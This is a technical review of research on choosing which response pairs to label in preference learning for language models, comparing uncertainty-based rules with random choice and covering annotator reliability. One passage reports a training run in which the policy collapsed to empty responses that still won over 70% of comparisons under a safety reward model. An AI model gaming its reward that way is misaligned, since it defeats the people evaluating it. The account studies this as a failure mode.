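Li and colleagues also simulated a system that learns from its users, with the data arriving in twenty successive parts. Their rule for this setting was to show the response with the highest predicted reward alongside another from a high-scoring group. This earned more total reward than showing random pairs, the top two responses, or the highest and lowest. The comparison with the highest and lowest is of little use for judging label efficiency, because total reward counts both responses shown and those pairs always include the lowest-scored one. The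 top two responses have the highest predicted reward at each step, so their lower total suggests that the system learned less from them. This fits the broader finding that some contrast between responses is useful, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is the best way to create it.

### What the successful systems share

The online systems of Asghari and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Singhal and colleagues all have a reward model separate from the policy, and an ensemble that keeps learning as labels arrive. They also choose from many fresh candidate responses, sixteen in Asghari and colleagues' system and twenty in AERO.

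Regular updates keep the ensemble's disagreement up to date with the labels collected so far, as long as its members do not all converge on the same predictions. Singhal and colleagues checked for this convergence by measuring the spread of the members' votes. The average spread was 0.44 early in training, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 near the end, so their predictions did not converge.

A separate reward model also lets one label influence more than one training pair. For each label from an annotator, the policy trains on four pairs in Asghari and colleagues' system, about 2.2 in AERO and 1.4 in SEA, compared with one in passive online DPO. If a well-chosen label makes the reward model more accurate, every pair that the reward model scores or labels can benefit. In ordinary DPO, the label directly affects only the pair that the annotator saw.

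This may help explain why XPO and APL, which have no separate reward model, gave less consistent results in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They also differ from SEA in how they explore, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. In SEA's own test, selection by the ensemble still helped when the policy trained only on the annotator's labels, so the additional training pairs are not essential. But the ensemble was a separate reward model that learned throughout training, so the test doesn't show whether a policy can choose equally useful pairs from its own implicit rewards.

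## Experiments where uncertainty does not beat random choice

Two studies from 2026 found that active selection often did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. Oh et al. retested APL, which selects pairs using the policy's own implicit rewards. Melikidze et al. applied nine selection rules, including several based on an ensemble, to responses from thirty language models.

### What APL first achieved

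APL stands for active preference learning. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed it for DPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts and generate two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Compute the gap in implicit reward between the two responses.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the widest gaps to the annotator.
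4. Return the policy to its starting weights and retrain it on all the labels so far.

A second version starts with a larger batch of prompts and keeps those for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy. It estimates entropy by summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it tends to select prompts with long answers.

The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter model to complete film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts. These are averages over nine random seeds, with standard errors of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

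| Task | Labels | Random | Widest gap | Entropy, then widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The selection rules hardly differ at 128 labels because the implicit rewards contain no information about preferences before training. After that, APL has a small but fairly steady lead. On reviews, training on the 512 labels chosen by the widest gap in implicit reward works almost as well as training on 768 random ones.

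Muldrew and colleagues argue that a wide implicit reward gap is useful when the policy is confidently wrong, because DPO then makes a large correction. With a gap of 2, DPO weights the update by 0.88 if the policy ranked the pair wrongly and by 0.12 if it ranked it correctly. But if the policy is right 70% of the time, the average weight is only 0.35, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. A wide gap raises the average weight only if the policy is wrong more than half the time, which seems unlikely after a round or two of training.

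But the update also depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, which the weight multiplies. This difference is probably larger when the responses are less alike, so APL may have worked because it found pairs of clearly different responses, whether or not the policy had ranked them correctly.

APL also had only one pair of responses for each prompt, and its rule chose which prompts to label, so the results don't separate the benefit of better pairs from the benefit of better prompts. On reviews, selecting prompts this way required generating 8,000 responses for every 128 labels, while random choice needed only 256.

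### The retest

Oh and colleagues used the second, two-stage version. They trained four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and continued each round from the latest weights instead of starting again. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with about 10,000 examples each. Random choice and APL had the same label budget, and they ran each combination of task, judge and model with three random seeds.

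The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge supplied the labels and measured the final win rate against the starting model. To check the win rate, the researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. It also had the higher rate in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows seven combinations, including the most extreme.

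| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate: random | Win rate: APL | Benchmarks: random | Benchmarks: APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
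| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 | −9.40 |

The large benchmark losses come from runs that collapsed. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver is a safety reward model, and an empty response contains nothing harmful.

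APL helped most clearly by preventing such collapses with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Under the Beaver judge, random choice had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what would result if one run lost roughly 30 points and the other two barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL reduces this kind of variance in fragile settings.

The evidence that APL leads to fewer large benchmark losses than random choice is thin. Average losses of more than nine points appear in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three of the 27 with APL. If each of these losses reflects one collapsed run, then six of 81 runs collapsed with random choice and three of 81 with APL, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the Skywork judge on the instruction task, Gemma-2B lost as much accuracy under APL as under random choice.

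With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, APL did better on the benchmarks for all three models but had lower win rates. One possible reason is that APL changed the policy less. The study does not report KL distances, which would help settle this.

APL's cycles take about twenty times as long. That might be acceptable if APL saved expensive labels, but in these results it usually produced a worse policy from the same number of labels. The comparison covers only the end of training, so APL could have been ahead earlier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, APL started quickly with one judge before falling behind.

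The retest provides little evidence about ensemble uncertainty, because neither entropy nor a wide implicit reward gap measures whether several different reward estimates could still fit the labels collected so far. Oh and colleagues list using only one active method as a limitation.

### Models with more to learn

Oh and colleagues think that active selection has little to add because modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, and their varied responses make random pairs informative enough. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report results that partly support this. They fine-tuned two models on reasoning problems over four rounds, each with 300 labels from GPT-5, which could see the correct answers. The table compares random choice with a rule that combines entropy and confidence.

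| Model | Problems | Accuracy before training | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama3-8B | MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

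Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when the model has more room to improve. The Qwen results are the best evidence, because the same model gains eight points from active selection on the physics problems and almost nothing on the two sets where it started strong. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Llama3-8B began at 4.6% on MATH, and active selection added only one point, perhaps because annotators often have little reason to prefer one wrong solution over another. These are single figures without error ranges, so the small differences may be noise.

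Xu and colleagues also describe their version of APL as choosing pairs with low confidence, whereas the original by Muldrew and colleagues looks for pairs that the policy ranks with high confidence. The two papers' results for "APL" are therefore not evidence about the same method.

### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues test ensemble uncertainty more directly. For each of about 60,000 prompts, thirty models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote one response, and a selection rule picked two of these responses. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. An ensemble of twenty small heads on a frozen reward model learned from the results after every 64 prompts.

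The researchers used the completed dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model twice, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model. They tested the DPO policy on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward model on RewardBench 2.

Two of the nine rules were new. DRTS, or double reverse Thompson sampling, pairs the response that scores highest in one random draw with the response that scores lowest in another. In the earlier example with responses A to D, it would choose A–D about two-thirds of the time and B–D otherwise. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, without random draws.

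One of the other rules, DeltaQwen, always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. It assumes the larger model's response is better, so it needs no judge.

In the table, the score gap is the judge's average score for the winning response minus its average for the losing one. The gains are improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

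| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Score gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback (best of four and a random other) | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best-versus-worst | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
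| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.008 in the DPO column or 0.02 in the reward-model column as significant, based on the variation between repeated runs. By that standard, InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random choice for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better, with no significant difference between them. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of prompts, where random choice gained 0.033 to 0.052, InfoMax gained 0.012 to 0.020, and DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 0.088 to 0.114.

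The new rules also needed far fewer labels, producing better DPO policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. But they require generating more responses per prompt. At thirty per prompt, 10,000 prompts require 300,000 responses, compared with 120,000 for 60,000 random pairs.

The reward-model results are much less clear. InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just short of the threshold. DRTS and DeltaUCB led by more, but when the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, their gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random choice. For DPO, the five-seed averages were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the random result. The averages may be lower partly because the researchers had tuned the ensemble's settings for each rule, except random choice, which has no ensemble. They tuned using benchmark performance,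 which tends to favour lucky runs.

### Two strong answers or two weak ones

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the DPO results to the gap in score between the two responses compared. They argue that a wide gap gives DPO a clearer signal of which response to prefer. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response, so they tend to compare two strong ones. With double Thompson sampling, the average winner scored 4.86 and the average loser 4.58. With DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

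The score gaps fit this well. Every rule with a gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.111, while those with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05. However, the rules with the widest gaps also had the worst losing responses, so the comparison can't show whether DPO benefits from the gap itself or from training against clearly bad responses.

InfoMax failed for a different reason. Its winning responses scored 3.67 on average, while the average response under random choice scored 4.04. The large models in the pool almost always scored well, so the ensemble's uncertainty about them was low. Because the small, older models were erratic, InfoMax kept comparing their responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues had anticipated this weakness.

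This version of InfoMax also differs from the maximum-variance rule in the successful online systems. It sets upper and lower bounds on each response's score separately, then picks the pair with the widest range of predicted win probabilities. Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 1, and another scores them 3 and 3. Both members give each response a 50% chance of winning, so the variance of the prediction is zero. But with bounds one standard deviation from the mean, each response could score anywhere from 1 to 3. The predicted chance that the first one wins then ranges from 12% to 88%, so InfoMax would treat the pair as very uncertain.

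### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on the hypothesis of Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. It holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is as good as what it already writes. More exactly, there are natural pairs for which:

- the better response is no better than the model's current ability, so imitating it doesn't help, and
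- training the model to prefer it over the worse response raises the model's quality above that of either response.

A small experiment shows this effect. Before training, a Llama model with three billion parameters used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, because the model put nearly every word in its own heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs where both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

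The effect also appears with ordinary response quality. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model at least about as strong as a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the better remaining responses lowered its benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it on the pairs with DPO raised the average to 64.5. In a larger test, they trained a Tulu model to prefer responses from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 reached with the original Tulu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge.

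Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Its accuracy depends on the cosine between its weights and the true weights. Call this α₀ for the student being trained, and α_c and α_r for the better and worse teachers. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse one's helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the teachers' difference in errors) > 0.

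If the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the condition holds if the overlap is below 0.09. Unrelated errors in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.01. Two weak teachers can therefore improve a stronger student, provided training stops before the student also learns their mistakes. Language models trained on similar text may share errors, which would make the condition harder to meet.

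The hypothesis doesn't claim that a wider gap is always better. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. The policy became less likely to write either response, which the researchers suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than its own. The same problem could affect double Thompson sampling, which mostly compares strong responses from large models.

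The gap of 0.96 for random pairs does not show that they are already past the 0.55 plateau, because the two gaps are measured differently. Geng and colleagues subtract the smaller model's average score from the larger one's, so prompts on which the smaller model does better reduce the gap. The 0.96 is the winner's score minus the loser's, which would be positive even if both responses came from the same model.

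### Useful pairs with predictable labels

DeltaQwen had the highest DPO gain and used no labels. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of their pairs. Training with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's response was always treated as the better one. When the quality gap is wide, a simple rule can predict most of the annotator's labels.

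A wide-gap pair can be an excellent training example for DPO even though its label contains almost no information. This removes much of the apparent conflict with the information formula, under which close pairs are the most informative. The online systems of Asghari and colleagues and of Singhal and colleagues collect labels on uncertain pairs and train the policy partly on wide-gap ones.

DeltaQwen's pairs were the worst for training a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

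### When uncertainty helps

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why uncertainty helps in some and not in others.

| Experiment | Candidates | What learns from the chosen pairs | Rule | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | one fixed model | reward model | double Thompson sampling | better |
| Liu and colleagues | current policy | ensemble, and policy through DPO | Thompson sampling and variance | better |
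| Asghari and colleagues | current policy | reward model, and policy through its scores | maximum variance | better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | thirty other models | reward model, trained afterwards | InfoMax | about equal |
| Melikidze and colleagues | thirty other models | policy through DPO, trained afterwards | InfoMax | worse |

The best-tested explanation is the type of learner, because Melikidze and colleagues trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs. InfoMax did slightly better than random choice for the reward model and clearly worse for the DPO policy. But double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice for both, and Liu and colleagues found that ensemble selection helped even when DPO trained only on the annotator's labels. InfoMax often compared two poor responses, which Liu and colleagues' mixed rule avoids by always choosing a promising first response.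 Unlike double Thompson sampling, the mixed rule doesn't require the second response to be strong too.

Melikidze and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with two other losses, IPO and SimPO, to test whether the results depend on DPO.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
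| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS's lead over random choice shrinks from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also beat every selection rule with DPO, so changing the loss helped more than changing the pairs. Much of the benefit of wide gaps may therefore be specific to DPO. InfoMax did badly with all three losses, and its IPO policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the mathematics problems.

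The source of the candidate responses probably matters too. When they come from thirty models of very different strength, a selection rule can end up favouring the weak models or the strong ones. It has less room to do this when all the responses come from a single policy. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the fifteen largest models, its DPO gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest, the gain was 0.090. DRTS evidently needs some weak responses in the pool, which a good current policy might not supply. The researchers didn't test random choice or InfoMax on the smaller pools, so these results don't show whether uncertainty would do better there.

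None of these studies isolates the effect of when the model is trained. Unlike the policies in the online systems, the Tulu model of Melikidze and colleagues wrote none of the candidates and trained only once the dataset was complete. Labels on responses of its own that it was uncertain about might have been more useful, because they would have corrected things it was likely to write. A direct test would apply the same selection rules to the model's own responses and to responses it did not write, using both a fixed dataset and continual updates for each.

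The result can also depend on how uncertainty is estimated. In reward-learning experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection beat random selection when the uncertainty came from an ensemble of networks, but not when it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. Even with a good estimate, active selection can choose many examples that teach the same thing. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding a bonus for prompts unlike those already in the training data. Random choice provides some of that variety without a bonus, which may partly explain why it is such a strong baseline for reward models.

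## Evidence from human annotators and working pipelines

Researchers have rarely used human labels to compare selection rules. When they have, they have mostly measured the accuracy of a reward model, not the quality of a trained policy.

### An ensemble rule from 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched two one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, then used the maximum-variance rule with an ensemble of three reward models to choose which ones to show people.

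People gave 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. But the test comparing this rule with random selection used synthetic labels, calculated from each task's true score, so it doesn't show whether the rule saved any human work. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the rule made performance worse. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar test on a simulated control task, where choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over uniform selection.

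The agents generally learned faster from synthetic labels than from human ones. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except on one task where they were more efficient. This difference of up to a factor of two is as large as some of the reductions in labeling attributed to selection rules in simulated experiments.

Labels were cheap in this setting. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computation cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Saving labels matters more for language models because annotators have to read the text they compare. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at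 five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work.

### Replaying stored human labels

Gleave and Irving avoided that expense by reusing an existing dataset of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels and used each selection rule to choose which ones to reveal. They applied the rule to sixteen random comparisons at a time, revealing one label from each group until they had 4,096.

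None of three methods for choosing pairs produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The methods were maximum variance, a form of Thompson sampling, and choosing the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers simulated labels from known probabilities so that they could measure the error in each prediction. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and this error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Asghari and colleagues' later ensemble partly addresses this by including a fixed random network in each head.

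*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* replays the same Reddit comparisons and identifies another problem, repeated prompts. The information formula of Houlsby and colleagues, used alone, was again no better than random choice on Reddit posts, and only about 70% of the prompts in each batch it selected were distinct. The paper's own method, BAL-PM, gives a bonus to unfamiliar prompts, and nearly every prompt in its batches was distinct.

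BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to perform as well on held-out Reddit comparisons, and about 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries. The reward models were trained on Reddit labels in both cases. The 2,284 news comparisons only tested whether the models transferred to another kind of text. The Reddit saving was similar, at 31% to 32%, with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of seven billion.

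Predictions improved only slightly, however. On the Reddit test, the average log loss ranged from roughly 0.63 to 0.61 as labels accumulated, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. When a learning curve is that flat, even a slight improvement takes thousands of additional labels.

Replay lets researchers compare rules on the same labels, including genuine human errors, and repeat the experiment without paying for more labels. But a rule can only choose among pairs already in the dataset. The Reddit data has about 14,000 distinct prompts, with an average of between six and seven comparisons each, whereas Asghari and colleagues' rule chooses from 120 possible pairs for each prompt. Gleave and Irving warn that newly generated pairs might be more informative, in which case replay underestimates the benefit of active selection.

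BAL-PM's result could also overestimate the benefit of choosing responses online. Much of its advantage comes from avoiding repeated prompts, and an online system that draws a new prompt for every comparison has few repeats to avoid. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random choice in a test on stored human comparisons, but it also chose prompts and pairs together.

Replay can't test the online form of policy-versus-reference selection, because no policy is improving and generating responses. The BAL-PM study also didn't train a policy on the finished reward model.

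### How working pipelines form their pairs

The best human evidence from a working pipeline is about where the responses come from. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages: 44,000 between responses from their initial model, 52,000 between responses that a preference model had picked from several samples (usually sixteen), and 22,000 between responses from models already trained with RLHF. Annotators saw two responses from the same model or from two different ones.

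They then trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one on only the initial comparisons and the other on an even mixture of all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. People both supplied the labels and judged the result, so this is stronger evidence about human preferences than most of the later experiments provide. But the mixture changed the quality and freshness of the responses at the same time, and no run varied the rule for pairing them.

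Crowdworkers also reported that models that picked from sixteen samples were slower to respond, so Anthropic raised the workers' pay. When annotators wait during a live conversation, generating extra candidates takes up their time as well as computation.

Meta used a different rule for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta said it did this to make the responses as diverse as possible. Although Meta collected more than a million labels, its report does not compare this method with any other way of forming pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same practice, with two different models for each prompt and new models after each round. The open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also pairs responses from two models, and three to five people judged each pair.

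These pipelines discard many of the close comparisons they collect. Llama 3 was trained only on pairs where the annotator called one response "better" or "significantly better", and Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences. An uncertainty-maximising rule would probably send annotators more close pairs. If it raised the discarded share from 30% to 60%, each hundred labels would yield 40 usable pairs instead of 70. A developer adopting such a rule would also have to reconsider the filter.

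Some recent open recipes use no human labels at this stage. For its reasoning models, *Olmo 3* (2025) used Geng and colleagues' idea of learning from the contrast between a stronger and a weaker model. Across 200,000 prompts, it always labeled the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

DPO on these pairs raised the smaller Olmo model's benchmark average from 70.1 to 72.7, whereas further training to imitate the larger Qwen model's responses made Olmo worse. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the average was 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it. The developers did not compare their pairs with random or uncertain pairs. Because other models wrote all the responses, the result also provides little evidence about choosing pairs online.

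### How people judge close pairs

Several studies suggest that people are less reliable when two responses are close, although they define closeness differently.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 2's developers grouped held-out comparisons by how strongly the annotator preferred one response, then checked how often their reward models predicted the annotator's choice in each group.

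| Source | What it measures | Clearest pairs | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | same person prefers the same response again | 73.9% | 58.6% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | agreement between people (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| *Llama 2*, helpfulness | reward model predicts the choice | 80.7% | 54.7% |
| *Llama 2*, safety | reward model predicts the choice | 94.3% | 55.3% |

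The first row is based on only 75 repeated judgements, so chance could explain the difference. It also counts a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement. The Llama 2 figures come from far more data but reflect both human inconsistency and the reward model's mistakes. The Llama 2 paper also reports that human agreement was higher on distinct pairs, but gives no figures. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found the same tendency for judgements of persuasiveness, where two people agreed only 56% of the time overall.

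None of these studies plots human agreement against a reward gap. Bai and colleagues come closest, grouping comparisons by the difference between the preference model's two scores. For helpfulness, the model's accuracy closely followed the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. Bradley-Terry therefore seems to describe the average choice well, at least on familiar kinds of response. However, this test is easy to pass, because the model had learned its scores by fitting a sigmoid to similar labels, and the data excluded the weakest preferences.

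Close pairs also become more common as the policy improves, whichever rule is used to select pairs. Bai and colleagues' final preference model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the initial model, 70% between those picked from several samples, and 67% between those from RLHF-trained models. Good responses tend to have similar scores, and telling them apart may take more skill. Even two random responses from a strong policy may therefore be hard for an annotator to compare.

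Data on annotation time is scarcer. In laboratory experiments, people generally take longer to choose between options of similar value, and the same probably holds for long answers that annotators have to reread. Christiano and colleagues report an average of three to five seconds per choice, but not how this varied with the similarity of the clips. The omission matters when efficiency is measured in labels, because a rule that needs 40% fewer labels but doubles the time per label increases total human time by 20%.

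Some uncertain pairs may be easy to judge, because an ensemble's predictions can disagree about responses that a person finds very different. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) collected human comparisons between models, then reordered them to put first the pairs whose token probabilities differed most. The first fifth of the reordered comparisons contained up to 54% fewer ties than a random fifth. The method was for evaluating models, not training them, but it suggests that a selection rule favoring pairs that differ in content could leave annotators with fewer undecidable pairs.

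### Mistakes that simulated annotators leave out

Under Bradley-Terry, mistakes disappear as the reward gap grows. Real annotators also misread, lose concentration or press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(first response preferred) = 0.9 · σ(reward gap) + 0.05.

The better response then wins at most 95% of the time, however large the reward gap. A reward model that assumes pure Bradley-Terry would assign a reward gap of only 2.9 to a pair with a 95% win rate.

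This kind of error strengthens the case for close pairs. At a gap of 4, it takes about 50 labels instead of 14 to match one label on a tied pair, because a surprising choice on a lopsided pair is more likely to be a slip. Xing's model of limited attention weakens the case, because annotators can split evenly on a pair with a large gap. The best rule for human annotators depends partly on which kind of mistake they make more often.

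Other mistakes are systematic, so more labels would not average them out. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which annotators under time pressure favoured summaries that copied the opening sentences, and the model learned to copy. The members of an ensemble trained on such labels would agree on the mistake, so an uncertainty-maximising rule would no longer prioritise comparisons that test it.

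Simulated annotators have biases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge matched people's choices only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models from the Skywork family averaged 58.8%, even though the test used only pairs with a strong preference. The automatic judges chose the personalised answer much more often than people did. Agreement was higher on the tasks in *TaP* (2025), where language models agreed with people close to 80% of the time or more, about as often as people agreed with each other. The language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so replacing people with them removes much of the disagreement that a selection rule would have to handle.

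### Dividing labels between people and a model

One way to save human effort is to let the model label the pairs it is likely to get right. Xu and colleagues designed CoAct for this purpose, for problems with a definite final answer:

1. Generate eight solutions to each problem. Pair one that reaches the most common answer with one that reaches the least common, and provisionally prefer the first.
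2. Send the pairs whose most common answer has the least support to an outside annotator.
3. From the problems where the solutions mostly agree, also send those least like the problems the annotator has already confirmed.
4. Keep the model's own labels for the remaining pairs with strong agreement, and generate new problems modelled on the confirmed ones.

Step 3 is meant to select pairs where the model is confident but wrong. In the last round with Llama3-8B, the annotator disagreed with the model's preference on 83% to 87% of the selected pairs.

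After four rounds, CoAct brought Llama3-8B to 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% for the best of the other active rules. The lead came from the extra training data, which consisted of the model's own labels and new problems, rather than from the choice of which labels to request. Without that data, CoAct reached only 36.4%, and it also fell behind the same active rule on the other two sets of problems.

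Xu and colleagues also estimate how useful the model's labels are compared with correct ones. If a fraction ε of the model's labels is wrong at random, each label counts in their bound as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label. At the 76.4% accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' ensemble, that is 0.28, so it takes between three and four such labels to replace one from a perfect annotator. The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but the results of step 3 show that CoAct's mistakes were concentrated on unfamiliar problems.

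The paper presents CoAct as collaboration between people and AI, but its experiments used GPT-5 as the annotator. Removing GPT-5's access to the correct answers made little difference, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that strong language models can replace human annotators. However, the test only compared GPT-5 with and without the correct answers, and no people took part. If people did the annotation, step 2 would send them the problems on which the model's solutions disagree most, which are probably also the slowest to check.
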